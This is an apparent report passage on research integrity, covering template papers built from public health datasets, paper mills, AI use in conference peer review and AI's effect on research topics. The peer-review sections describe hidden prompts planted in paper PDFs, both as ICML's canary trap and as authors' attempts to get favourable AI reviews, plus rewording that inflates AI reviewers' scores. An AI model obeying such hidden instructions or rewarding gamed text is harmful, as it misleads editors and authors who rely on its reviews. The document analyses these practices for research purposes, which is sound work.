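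They used Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that still works when the tests are correlated, as tests on the same people often are. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, which is about 3.93. Plain Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all 28 results, since the largest p-value was 0.044.

The finding is mostly not a result of choosing a stricter method, because 28 is surely too low a count of the tests. Dividing the significance thresholds by 3.93 has the same effect as running plain Benjamini–Hochberg on 110 tests, which is not many for a survey with 700 variables. If the unpublished tests all missed significance, plain Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the same 13 results for any total between about 100 and 300 tests. Nobody knows the real total, and some of the 15 results that failed may still be true.

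A factor that is still associated with depression after the correction isn't necessarily a cause of it. Maupin and colleagues describe three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. In a more thorough analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and for whether people could reliably get enough food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the more thorough analysis had two.

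### Beyond NHANES

Spick and colleagues applied a broader test to 36 health and biomedical datasets. They used each dataset's trend from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use it in 2023 to 2025. Nine datasets ended up far above their forecasts, and the titles of their papers had also become more uniform. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the 2022 figure. Papers that mention genomics, which served as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold. Nine annual figures are few data points for a forecast, and the number of papers can also grow because a dataset's owner adds new data, so not all of the excess papers are low-quality.

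Papers based on CDC WONDER, a free US collection of public health data, increased fastest. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, counted 88 in 2021 and 1,223 in 2025. The average number of authors rose from two to eight, although one person could do the analyses at a desk. The team read 40 of the papers, chosen at random. All used the same statistical method and software, and their limitations sections were essentially identical, but the author lists were completely different.

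These papers pass peer review and appear in indexed journals, so systematic review searches will pick them up, as GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) warns. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of a different group, nearly 2,000 papers connected to one suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents already cite those papers frequently.

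### Who gains

Authors gain a publication to list on their CVs. Many hospital doctors need publications for promotion but have no time or money for research, and medical graduates want them for applications to US residencies. Richardson (2024) describes a training company that offers such graduates publications and makes them sign a statement accepting sole responsibility for the content, including any fabrication.

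Paper mills charge the most for first and last authorship, and they raise the price once a journal has accepted the paper, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account. Public data suit this business well. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that a respected survey gives a paper instant credibility, and since the data are real, checks for faked data or images will find nothing.

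Many journals earn a fee for each paper they accept. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told The Beiruter that publishers are "essentially following the money" (*AI-generated research is testing the credibility of science*). Conferences also collect registration fees. This is an incentive failure because publishers and conferences benefit while the literature gets worse.

People can also trade authorship without paying each other. In July 2026, Retraction Watch's *Medical student in Nepal behind busy research factory* exposed a network of nearly 1,000 people on WhatsApp. Its organiser, a second-year medical student, had nearly 120 publications on Google Scholar. In messages, the organiser offered authorship to someone who could present in the United States, and "guaranteed authorship" to collaborators with fee waivers from two publishers. Retraction Watch found no sign that the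 network sold authorship for cash. The organiser denied trading authorship solely for presentations and rejected the label "paper mill".

There is very little evidence that AI was used in this case. A former member thought that a chatbot had written the outline of one review paper, and said that eight members then each wrote a section. In another message, the organiser asked for five people who could each write up a CDC paper within four days, with "all work done". This request suggests that the group did not rely on a chatbot for all its writing, though members may have used chatbots for their own sections.

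The risks to authors are small or delayed. In July 2026 China's National Health Commission published 28 cases of research misconduct (新京报, *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例*, 2026). In one case, which involved traded experimental data, the corresponding author is barred from publicly funded research for ten years, but the paper had appeared in 2022.

### How much of this is due to AI

The rise began too early for chatbots to have started it. The 2022 total of 33 NHANES papers was already eight times the earlier average, and most of those papers must have been in print or in press when ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. One of the software packages for downloading the data dates from 2019 or earlier. Paper mills are even older. In one of the lists of suspected mill papers used for *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, the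 number of papers peaked between 2019 and 2020.

Papers using the nine datasets also took off at different times. NHANES papers broke with their trend in 2023 and papers on the US drug side-effect database FAERS did so in 2024, while CDC WONDER papers had their largest acceleration in 2025. This pattern looks more like a template spreading from one dataset to the next than the effect of chatbots alone, which would probably have increased papers across the datasets at about the same time.

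However, the growth after 2022 was much larger than before, and the rewriting experiment shows that a chatbot can remove one of the remaining obstacles. The experiment does not show whether the 411 duplicates were written that way. Spick and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from outside whether the papers come from a coordinated mill or from many individuals who each use a language model. The most likely explanation is that career incentives, open data and ordinary software created the template paper, and that AI then made it easier to produce. Nobody has measured how much of the growth would have happened without AI. A useful first step would be to compare signs of AI writing in template papers with those in other papers from the same journals.

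### What journals now require

Frontiers, which published 22% of the papers in Suchak and colleagues' sample, has reported the most about its own measures. Since July 2024 it has required outside validation for health-dataset studies that use Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic variants as stand-ins for a factor to test whether it causes a disease. In 2025 it extended the requirement to all simple analyses of public data, which now need new experiments or data from the authors' own institution. *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), the publisher's own account, says that Mendelian randomisation submissions fell by 61% in the first month and by over 70% overall. Frontiers had rejected 5,513 of them by September 2025, along with 1,382 NHANES papers. So a publisher that depends on fees can turn papers away, at least once the problem threatens its reputation.

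PLOS says that submissions must meet common standards on the research question and the age of the dataset. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out five declarations that the journal asks for. Authors must list their similar papers from the past three years, explain what is original, cite other work on the same question in the same dataset, say how they handled multiple testing, and disclose any use of chatbots. But *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that a chatbot can write these explanations too. The list of earlier papers is probably the most useful item, because an editor can check it.

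Submissions to one publisher can fall without the total number of papers falling. In 2025, there were still 5.5 times as many publications using FinnGen, a Finnish genetic dataset popular for Mendelian randomisation, as in 2022. The boom in CDC WONDER papers was mainly in journals from two other publishers, Lippincott Williams and Elsevier. Maupin and colleagues suspect that restrictions elsewhere helped cause it, and think the number of these papers may fall in 2026.

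### Closing the data, and the cost to honest users

Suchak and colleagues want data owners to issue application numbers that every paper must quote. UK Biobank already makes researchers apply for access to its individual records, but NHANES did not require registration as of December 2025. Spick and colleagues go further, recommending controlled access and asking that authors register their analyses in advance.

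Their own figures give some reason to doubt that access control is enough. The nine flagged datasets include a Chinese ageing survey that requires an application, a set of intensive care records that requires credentials, and TriNetX, a health data network that requires an institutional licence. The number of papers using TriNetX grew eightfold, mostly from the United States, while the number using some genetic databases that anyone can download hardly changed. Advance registration seems the more promising half of the proposal because it would show how many tests researchers planned.

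Restrictions also affect researchers who did nothing wrong. Rudan and colleagues note that researchers in poorer countries can now work with data that would be far too expensive to collect at home, and they warn editors against judging papers by where they come from. A rule that demands new experiments or local data is hardest on these researchers. Rumi Chunara, who sometimes works with public data, is less concerned. In NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*, she says the policies are reasonable and the checklists take a lot of time but improve the work.

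Treating researchers as guilty by association harms them more than paperwork does. After the exposé, the preprint server Research Square withdrew three CDC WONDER papers because of the organiser's involvement in a "paper mill network". A co-author of two of them, a final-year medical student in Pakistan, told Retraction Watch that the other authors had done the analysis themselves, and that the server gave them no warning, evidence or chance to reply. The student supplied records of the work on one paper. Those records may not settle the matter, but the server could have asked for them before withdrawing the papers.

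Spick and colleagues also suggest, more radically, treating simple associations in open datasets as already available online and therefore not worth a paper. A data owner could actually make them available by testing every plausible pair of variables once, correcting for the full number of tests and posting the table. A paper on vitamin D and depression would then have to add something to the posted result, such as the adjustment for food security that made the link disappear.

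## AI in peer review at machine-learning conferences

Large machine-learning conferences have about three months to judge tens of thousands of papers, and they find enough reviewers by requiring authors to review. Health journals invite reviewers one at a time and can reject a template paper before review. A machine-learning conference paper counts as a full publication, often with at least as much prestige as a journal article. Authors therefore gain very little from writing a review compared with having a paper accepted.

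### Authors who have to review

Submissions to ICML, one of the largest of these conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. Graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

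ICML requires submitters to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a "reciprocal" reviewer, and a reviewer who neglects the job can lose all their own submissions. This makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers, but it also drafts people who would never have volunteered. In 2026 they averaged about five reviews each. The best reviewers got free registration.

A chatbot can write a passable review in minutes. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that an AI review cost 5.8 cents on average in their tests. Organisers notice a missing review at once, but a fluent AI review submitted by someone who never opened the paper looks much like any other. The reviewer saves a day's work, and the paper gets its full set of reviews even though one reviewer never checked it.

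### The estimate for ICLR 2026

ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. Pangram, which sells software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rest of Pangram's breakdown: 43% entirely human-written, 22% lightly edited by AI, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited.

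Pangram's estimate is broadly consistent with earlier academic work, though the company has a product to sell. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. Chatbots have become better and more popular since then.

ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so not all of the 15,899 reviews broke the rules. The organisers ran two detectors of their own on every review. When both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. They did not punish anyone on this evidence alone, because detectors make mistakes and some reviewers had reached a sound judgement and only wanted help with the wording.

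### The ICML experiment

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it set up two policies, which Kim and colleagues tested against each other with the organisers' cooperation. The conservative policy banned all use, apart from tools such as spelling checkers and web search. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but they could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an outline, questions for the authors or a draft.

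Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and the authors of 7,041 papers did. The other 16,877 papers in the main track were open to either. The experiment randomised papers and reviewers separately:

1. The organisers picked 1,686 of those 16,877 papers at random and gave them only reviewers who were under the ban. The remaining 15,191 could have reviewers of both kinds.
2. They also took 1,920 reviewers who had said that either policy was fine and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer from each group reviewed the same paper.

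The first comparison came out like this:

| Average per paper | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences are clearly larger than chance would explain. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in this comparison and 5.5% longer in the second, where reviewers from both groups had read the same papers. In the second comparison, the two groups' scores and confidence were practically the same.

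The small gain in quality is doubtful because it fell by half when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length and disappeared in the second comparison. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS had shown that padding a review with useless text makes people rate it more highly.

In July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, 1,486 reviewers and chairs answered an anonymous survey. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking the model for feedback on the paper or having it draft part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they did not know exactly what was allowed.

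### Why so little changed

If many reviewers ignored their policy, the two groups were more alike than the design intended, and the experiment would have missed part of any effect. Kim and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy did change what reviewers did. They ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group, and it classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy.

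It did not change it by much, though. The gap is 12.8 percentage points, which means that around 87 of every 100 reviewers may have worked the same way under either policy. The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points. If the whole difference came from the other 13 reviewers, the effect of AI on their scores could be as large as

0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55

Half a point on a six-point scale would decide many borderline papers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affects scores, but much weaker evidence that AI use itself hardly affects them.

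The survey suggests a tighter limit. In it, 77.5% of reviewers under the ban reported no AI use, compared with 8.5% under the permissive policy. With that 69-point gap, the same calculation gives a maximum effect of only 0.1. But most of these reviewers had been given a policy they wanted or accepted, and the respondents were keener than average. Pangram analyses only the text, so it misses reviewers who used a chatbot to understand a proof but wrote the review themselves. The true gap probably lies between the survey's figure and Pangram's.

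Another, simpler reason to expect little change is that the uses the permissive policy allowed leave the judgement to the reviewer. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a formula or fix the grammar has no particular reason to give a different score.

The mean score and the acceptance rate also would not show whether the conference accepted the right papers. If AI raised the scores of some weak papers and lowered those of an equal number of strong ones, both figures could stay the same while different papers were accepted. One survey respondent described being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and such changes can help or hurt a paper.

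Observational evidence suggests that AI-assisted reviews give slightly higher scores. At ICLR 2024, when the same paper received both an AI-assisted review and a human one, the AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. Because AI use was not randomised, the difference may arise because reviewers who choose to use AI are already more lenient.

### Hidden phrases and 497 rejected papers

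ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions to language models in the PDFs of papers under review, rather than by using an AI-text detector (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The hidden text, invisible to a human reader, told any language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests before the deadline, most models included both phrases over 80% of the time.

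The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contains both has almost certainly passed through a language model. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban.

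ICML caught 506 reviewers, whose 795 reviews had failed the test. It deleted these reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had failed. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. This penalty gives drafted reviewers a strong incentive to comply because it puts their own papers at risk. It is also harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper over a review they had nothing to do with, and on the papers that suddenly needed new reviewers.

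The 506 reviewers caught were roughly 5% of those under the ban. If the survey is representative, about another fifth used AI undetected, so the trap caught fewer than one offender in five. Agarwal and colleagues say that the trap is easy to get around and may catch only reviewers who paste in a PDF and copy out the result. Those are arguably the right reviewers to catch, since a reviewer who broke the ban to fix a few sentences did much less harm.

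NeurIPS used the same kind of trap later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converted a paper to Word, saw the hidden text and rejected the paper, thinking its authors had tried to cheat. Auer withdrew the accusation after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the paper, but that only helps if the reviewer asks them.

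Auer also objects in principle because a trap "presumes bad faith" in volunteers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

### Papers written for an AI reader

Auer's first suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide messages in their papers telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. ICLR and CVPR, a computer vision conference, treat this as misconduct. It is easy to prove because the hidden text is in the file.

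Authors can also influence an AI reviewer with visible text. Li and colleagues reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. The AI reviewer's rating rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. The average increase for these papers was 1.31 points out of 10 with one Google model and 0.88 with one OpenAI model. More than half of the papers that the AI had initially rated as clear rejections got a better rating. The AI reviewers also gave higher ratings for soundness, although the research had not changed.

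The gains are averaged over the successes only, so the effect on a typical paper is smaller. The 38% also counts a paper as a success if the best of three kinds of rewording worked. If rewording did nothing, three tests at the 5% level could still produce successes in up to 15% of papers, but the result is well above that. However, both reviewers were small, cheap models, and the effect was weaker on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, with significant increases in 20% of cases for one model and 5% for the other.

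*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model rewrote 60 ICLR papers. All three AI reviewers in the test raised more scores than they lowered. The rewritten papers also became more alike, and most of the new material was interpretation that the experiments did not justify. An author who has a paper rewritten this way can get a higher score for a worse paper. This is a case of gaming a score, or doing well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture.

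Authors who honestly disclose extensive AI use may receive lower ratings from AI reviewers. Leysen and colleagues changed only the compulsory AI-use statement in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly different ratings when the statement disclosed only help with writing, coding or analysis, but three gave lower ratings when it disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation where one AI reviewer made the decisions, this disclosure caused 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

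The record of AI agents supports extra doubt about experiments they run, but the reviewers had not checked the code or data in either version, so they were penalising only the admission that an agent was used. Authors who notice this will disclose less. A conference can easily avoid the problem by collecting the disclosure statements without showing them to the AI reviewer.

### How often AI reviewers repeat themselves

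A reviewer should give the same paper the same score each time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland test in which AI models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two others did so for only about a third.

This sounds worse than it is, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model that gives its usual score 94.5% of the time will pass it for

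0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

of the papers, if all papers are equally hard to score. The scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of the papers. Leysen and colleagues asked each of their AI reviewers for two reviews per paper and found different ratings in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had to write a full review first. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues had AI judges grade agent-written papers four times, GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%.

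Voss regards even a one-point change in a paper's score between two readings as a basic failure. Human reviewing did not meet that standard in 2021, when NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Consistent scoring is weak evidence of good reviewing, because a reviewer who gives every paper an 8 is perfectly consistent. The acceptance rate at ICLR 2026 was 27.4%, but in Leysen and colleagues' test, Jev, one of the two most consistent models, rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% of the same papers that highly. The choice of model therefore matters far more to an author than chance variation between two runs.

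Agreement with other reviewers is a more useful test. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) looked at 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that one human reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44, compared with 0.23 for a single human. Two OpenAI models also did better than a human on another sample. The samples are too small to quite rule out chance for any of these differences.

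The two OpenAI models separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers much better when asked for percentiles than when asked for ordinary ratings. Their ratings did no better than chance, while their percentiles ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 66% and 72% of the time. A conference that copies its human review form into a prompt may therefore miss most of the information the model could provide.

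Adding more AI reviewers has limited benefit. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) covers a test of eight models from different companies on 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and all eight missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ones.

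In the same test, AI systems also made the final decisions. They disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. This comparison favors the human reviews, because the conference had based its own decisions on them.

### The arithmetic of accusation

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results, required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. The track's chairs enforced this rule with the AI-text detector Pangram. They rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, normally without appeal. Another 123 would be rejected unless their authors could show that they had done the substantial work (NeurIPS, 2026).

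How many such accusations are wrong depends on how many authors are guilty, as well as on the detector. Take a conference with 24,000 papers and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones (these rates are invented for illustration):

| AI-written papers | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,160 of 2,400 | 216 of 21,600 | 9% |
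| 1 in 100 | 216 of 240 | 238 of 23,760 | 52% |

The detector has the same error rates in both rows, but in the second it flags more innocent authors than guilty ones because there are far more innocent authors. The second row is plausible, since Pangram flagged only about 1% of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026.

Most of the 178 papers flagged in the NeurIPS position paper track probably contained a lot of AI text. Even if people had written all 969 submissions, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged only about ten. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one at most. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) gives the company's own figure as roughly 1 in 10,000.

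The chairs also tested Pangram themselves. They ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and it flagged none of them as at least half AI text. This is reassuring but can't confirm very low false-positive rates, because a detector that wrongly flags nearly 2% of papers could still pass 159 in a row by luck. They then tried 12 kinds of AI help on short human-written passages. Pangram flagged none of the permitted kinds, but the test used only ten passages.

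The chairs then chose cautious thresholds. Pangram splits a text into passages and scores the paper by the percentage that look AI-written. Of the 178 rejected papers, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had additional evidence against them, such as an author with another rejected paper. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either said they did not use AI or not declared any use. The published error rates may not apply to this last group because its scores were lower.

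A rejected author ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%, all below the 80% line, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The scores depend heavily on the length of the passages, so they may not be comparable with the ones NeurIPS used. Still, they show that a respectable author's paper can get a substantial score, and the chairs would presumably say that such an author used AI carefully.

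A high detector score suggests that a model produced the wording, but the track's rule exists because the chairs want to know who did the thinking. This mismatch is a harder problem than the detector's error rate. The chairs concede that responsible and irresponsible AI use often look the same, and they put the burden of proof on the author. The 123 had to supply a version history with a draft from before the AI edits and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. An honest author who kept overwriting the same file would struggle to provide this evidence.

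Reviewers also risk being falsely accused of using AI to write their reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. At a conference with tens of thousands of reviews, even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations.

ICML's hidden phrases are better evidence than a style score because they show that a particular file was given to a language model. For papers, a conference could look for specific faults that an author can dispute, as ICLR did with invented references in 2026. At least three people checked each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. NeurIPS could have offered the 178 the same appeal it gave the 123. This would have taken the chairs some time, but it would have given any wrongly accused author a chance to have the decision reversed.

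### What AI adds to a review

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case for AI reviewing. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better "by every measure we could construct". Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons, as did an AI judge.

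The editors' verdict deserves more weight than the AI's, which may favour prose like its own. But editors can also mistake a long, well-organised review for a correct one, as the padding experiment showed. Other comparisons gave mixed results. Human reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's did. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

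AI can help human reviewers write better reports. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a language model suggested improvements to more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and, in a blind assessment, were rated more informative. This is one of the safer uses of AI in peer review because the reviewer still had to read the paper.

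*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at AAAI's 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. In the ICML survey, 53.9% supported a pilot of this kind, and 29.9% were against fully automated reviews. A label at least lets an area chair decide how much weight to give an AI review, which is impossible when a reviewer passes off a chatbot's opinion as their own.

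Checking for errors may be the best use of AI in peer review. In an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, researchers deliberately inserted a flaw, and only one of 79 human reviews caught it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already find some flaws of this kind. Leysen and colleagues propose that AI check a paper's claims, reproduce its results and look for mistakes in its references, while people judge whether the work is new or important. An author can verify a reported error by looking at the relevant line, whether a person or an AI found it.

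## More papers on fewer subjects

Conferences run short of reviewers partly because researchers keep writing more papers. In most fields, hiring committees and funders reward long publication lists. Two large studies suggest that AI makes these lists longer, but each also found a drawback for everyone else. The first study, which mostly covers machine learning as a research method, such as software that analyses medical images, found that research became concentrated on fewer topics. The second covers chatbots that help write papers, and it found that editors could no longer learn much about the work from how well a paper was written.

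### Careers with and without AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most developers of AI methods publish.

To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on titles and abstracts. The positive examples came from AI journals and conferences, and the negative ones were a random sample of other papers. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand to test the model, which scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It wrongly flagged one paper that used "deep" to describe uncertainty rather than neural networks. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or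 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They first led a project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members (an average of 1.99, compared with 2.89).

### How much of the gain comes from AI

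Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of having written one, while for a scientist with 100 papers the chance would be

1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

The paper's supplement has a much fairer comparison. Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations, which is still a useful advantage but far smaller than a threefold one.

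Even the smaller figure may be too high. A scientist who publishes little after the third year has few chances to become an AI user, so the "never used it" group will tend to include people whose careers slowed for other reasons. Some AI users may also have moved to a better-equipped lab in the year they started using AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

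### Measuring the spread of topics

They measured how widely a set of papers ranges in four steps:

1. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects end up close together.
2. Draw 1,000 AI papers at random from one discipline and average their coordinates to find the centre.
3. Measure the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This is the "knowledge extent" of the sample.
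4. Do the same for 1,000 papers without AI, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields. The measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but a second measure that uses the whole distribution gave the same result.

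AI papers also share a vocabulary and tend to cite the same methods papers, which could make two studies of unrelated diseases appear closer in subject than they are. More importantly, the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, so it cannot show that science as a whole has narrowed. Suppose a field studies 100 topics, and newcomers add AI papers on ten of them. The AI papers cover less ground than the rest, but the field still studies all 100 topics, and it loses some only if people abandon them for topics that suit AI better.

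In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked whole fields from 2015 to 2025, using 2.5 million full texts to measure how much the terms in random pairs of papers differed. This diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science had been narrowing since well before 2022, as researchers gathered around deep learning. In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall faster after chatbots arrived, but most of the fall disappeared once the team removed 105 stock phrases from text such as licences and contributor lists.

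This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in variety. It is weaker evidence against slow crowding into a few popular topics, which would barely change the average because two random papers have so little in common.

### Whether a narrower field does worse science

Hao and colleagues found that AI spreads fastest in topics with plenty of data. They worry that questions with little data, including some about how natural phenomena began, will be neglected. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Several groups may therefore be solving nearly the same problem without knowing it.

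It would help if more people worked on the same questions in fields where only about half of the claims replicate, such as the social and behavioural sciences. But groups that don't know about each other don't compare results, so they duplicate the work without checking it.

The team also tested whether a subfield's spread of topics is related to how often its papers are cited or how far they open new directions, and found almost no link. They conclude that diversity does no harm. The test also gives no sign that narrower subfields do worse on these two measures.

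In some cases, AI has also widened the range of subjects that scientists study. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out in the lab. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on those that already had one. AI supplied the missing data, which drew researchers to neglected subjects. Early-stage drug development has not shown a similar increase so far.

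Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed over a million papers and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth. AI papers could still cover less ground as a group, because each may combine an AI method with a problem in a new way while many of the problems are closely related. Citation counts also depend on what is fashionable. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) lists unwarranted citations and higher retraction rates among the patterns in some fields that need a closer look.

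AI's effect on the range of subjects scientists study may also change direction as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Gans in which modest AI makes it easier to work on well-understood questions, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to take on novel ones. If that is right, averages over 45 years in which most tools were simpler are a poor guide to the effects of late-2026 AI.

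### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a scientist starts writing with a chatbot. Few authors disclose chatbot use, so the team inferred it from the words in 2.1 million preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2018 to June 2024.

They first counted words in abstracts from before 2023, which people had almost certainly written themselves. Then they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite these abstracts and counted again. A newer set of texts should be a mixture of the two. If α is the share that AI wrote, then for any word

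observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

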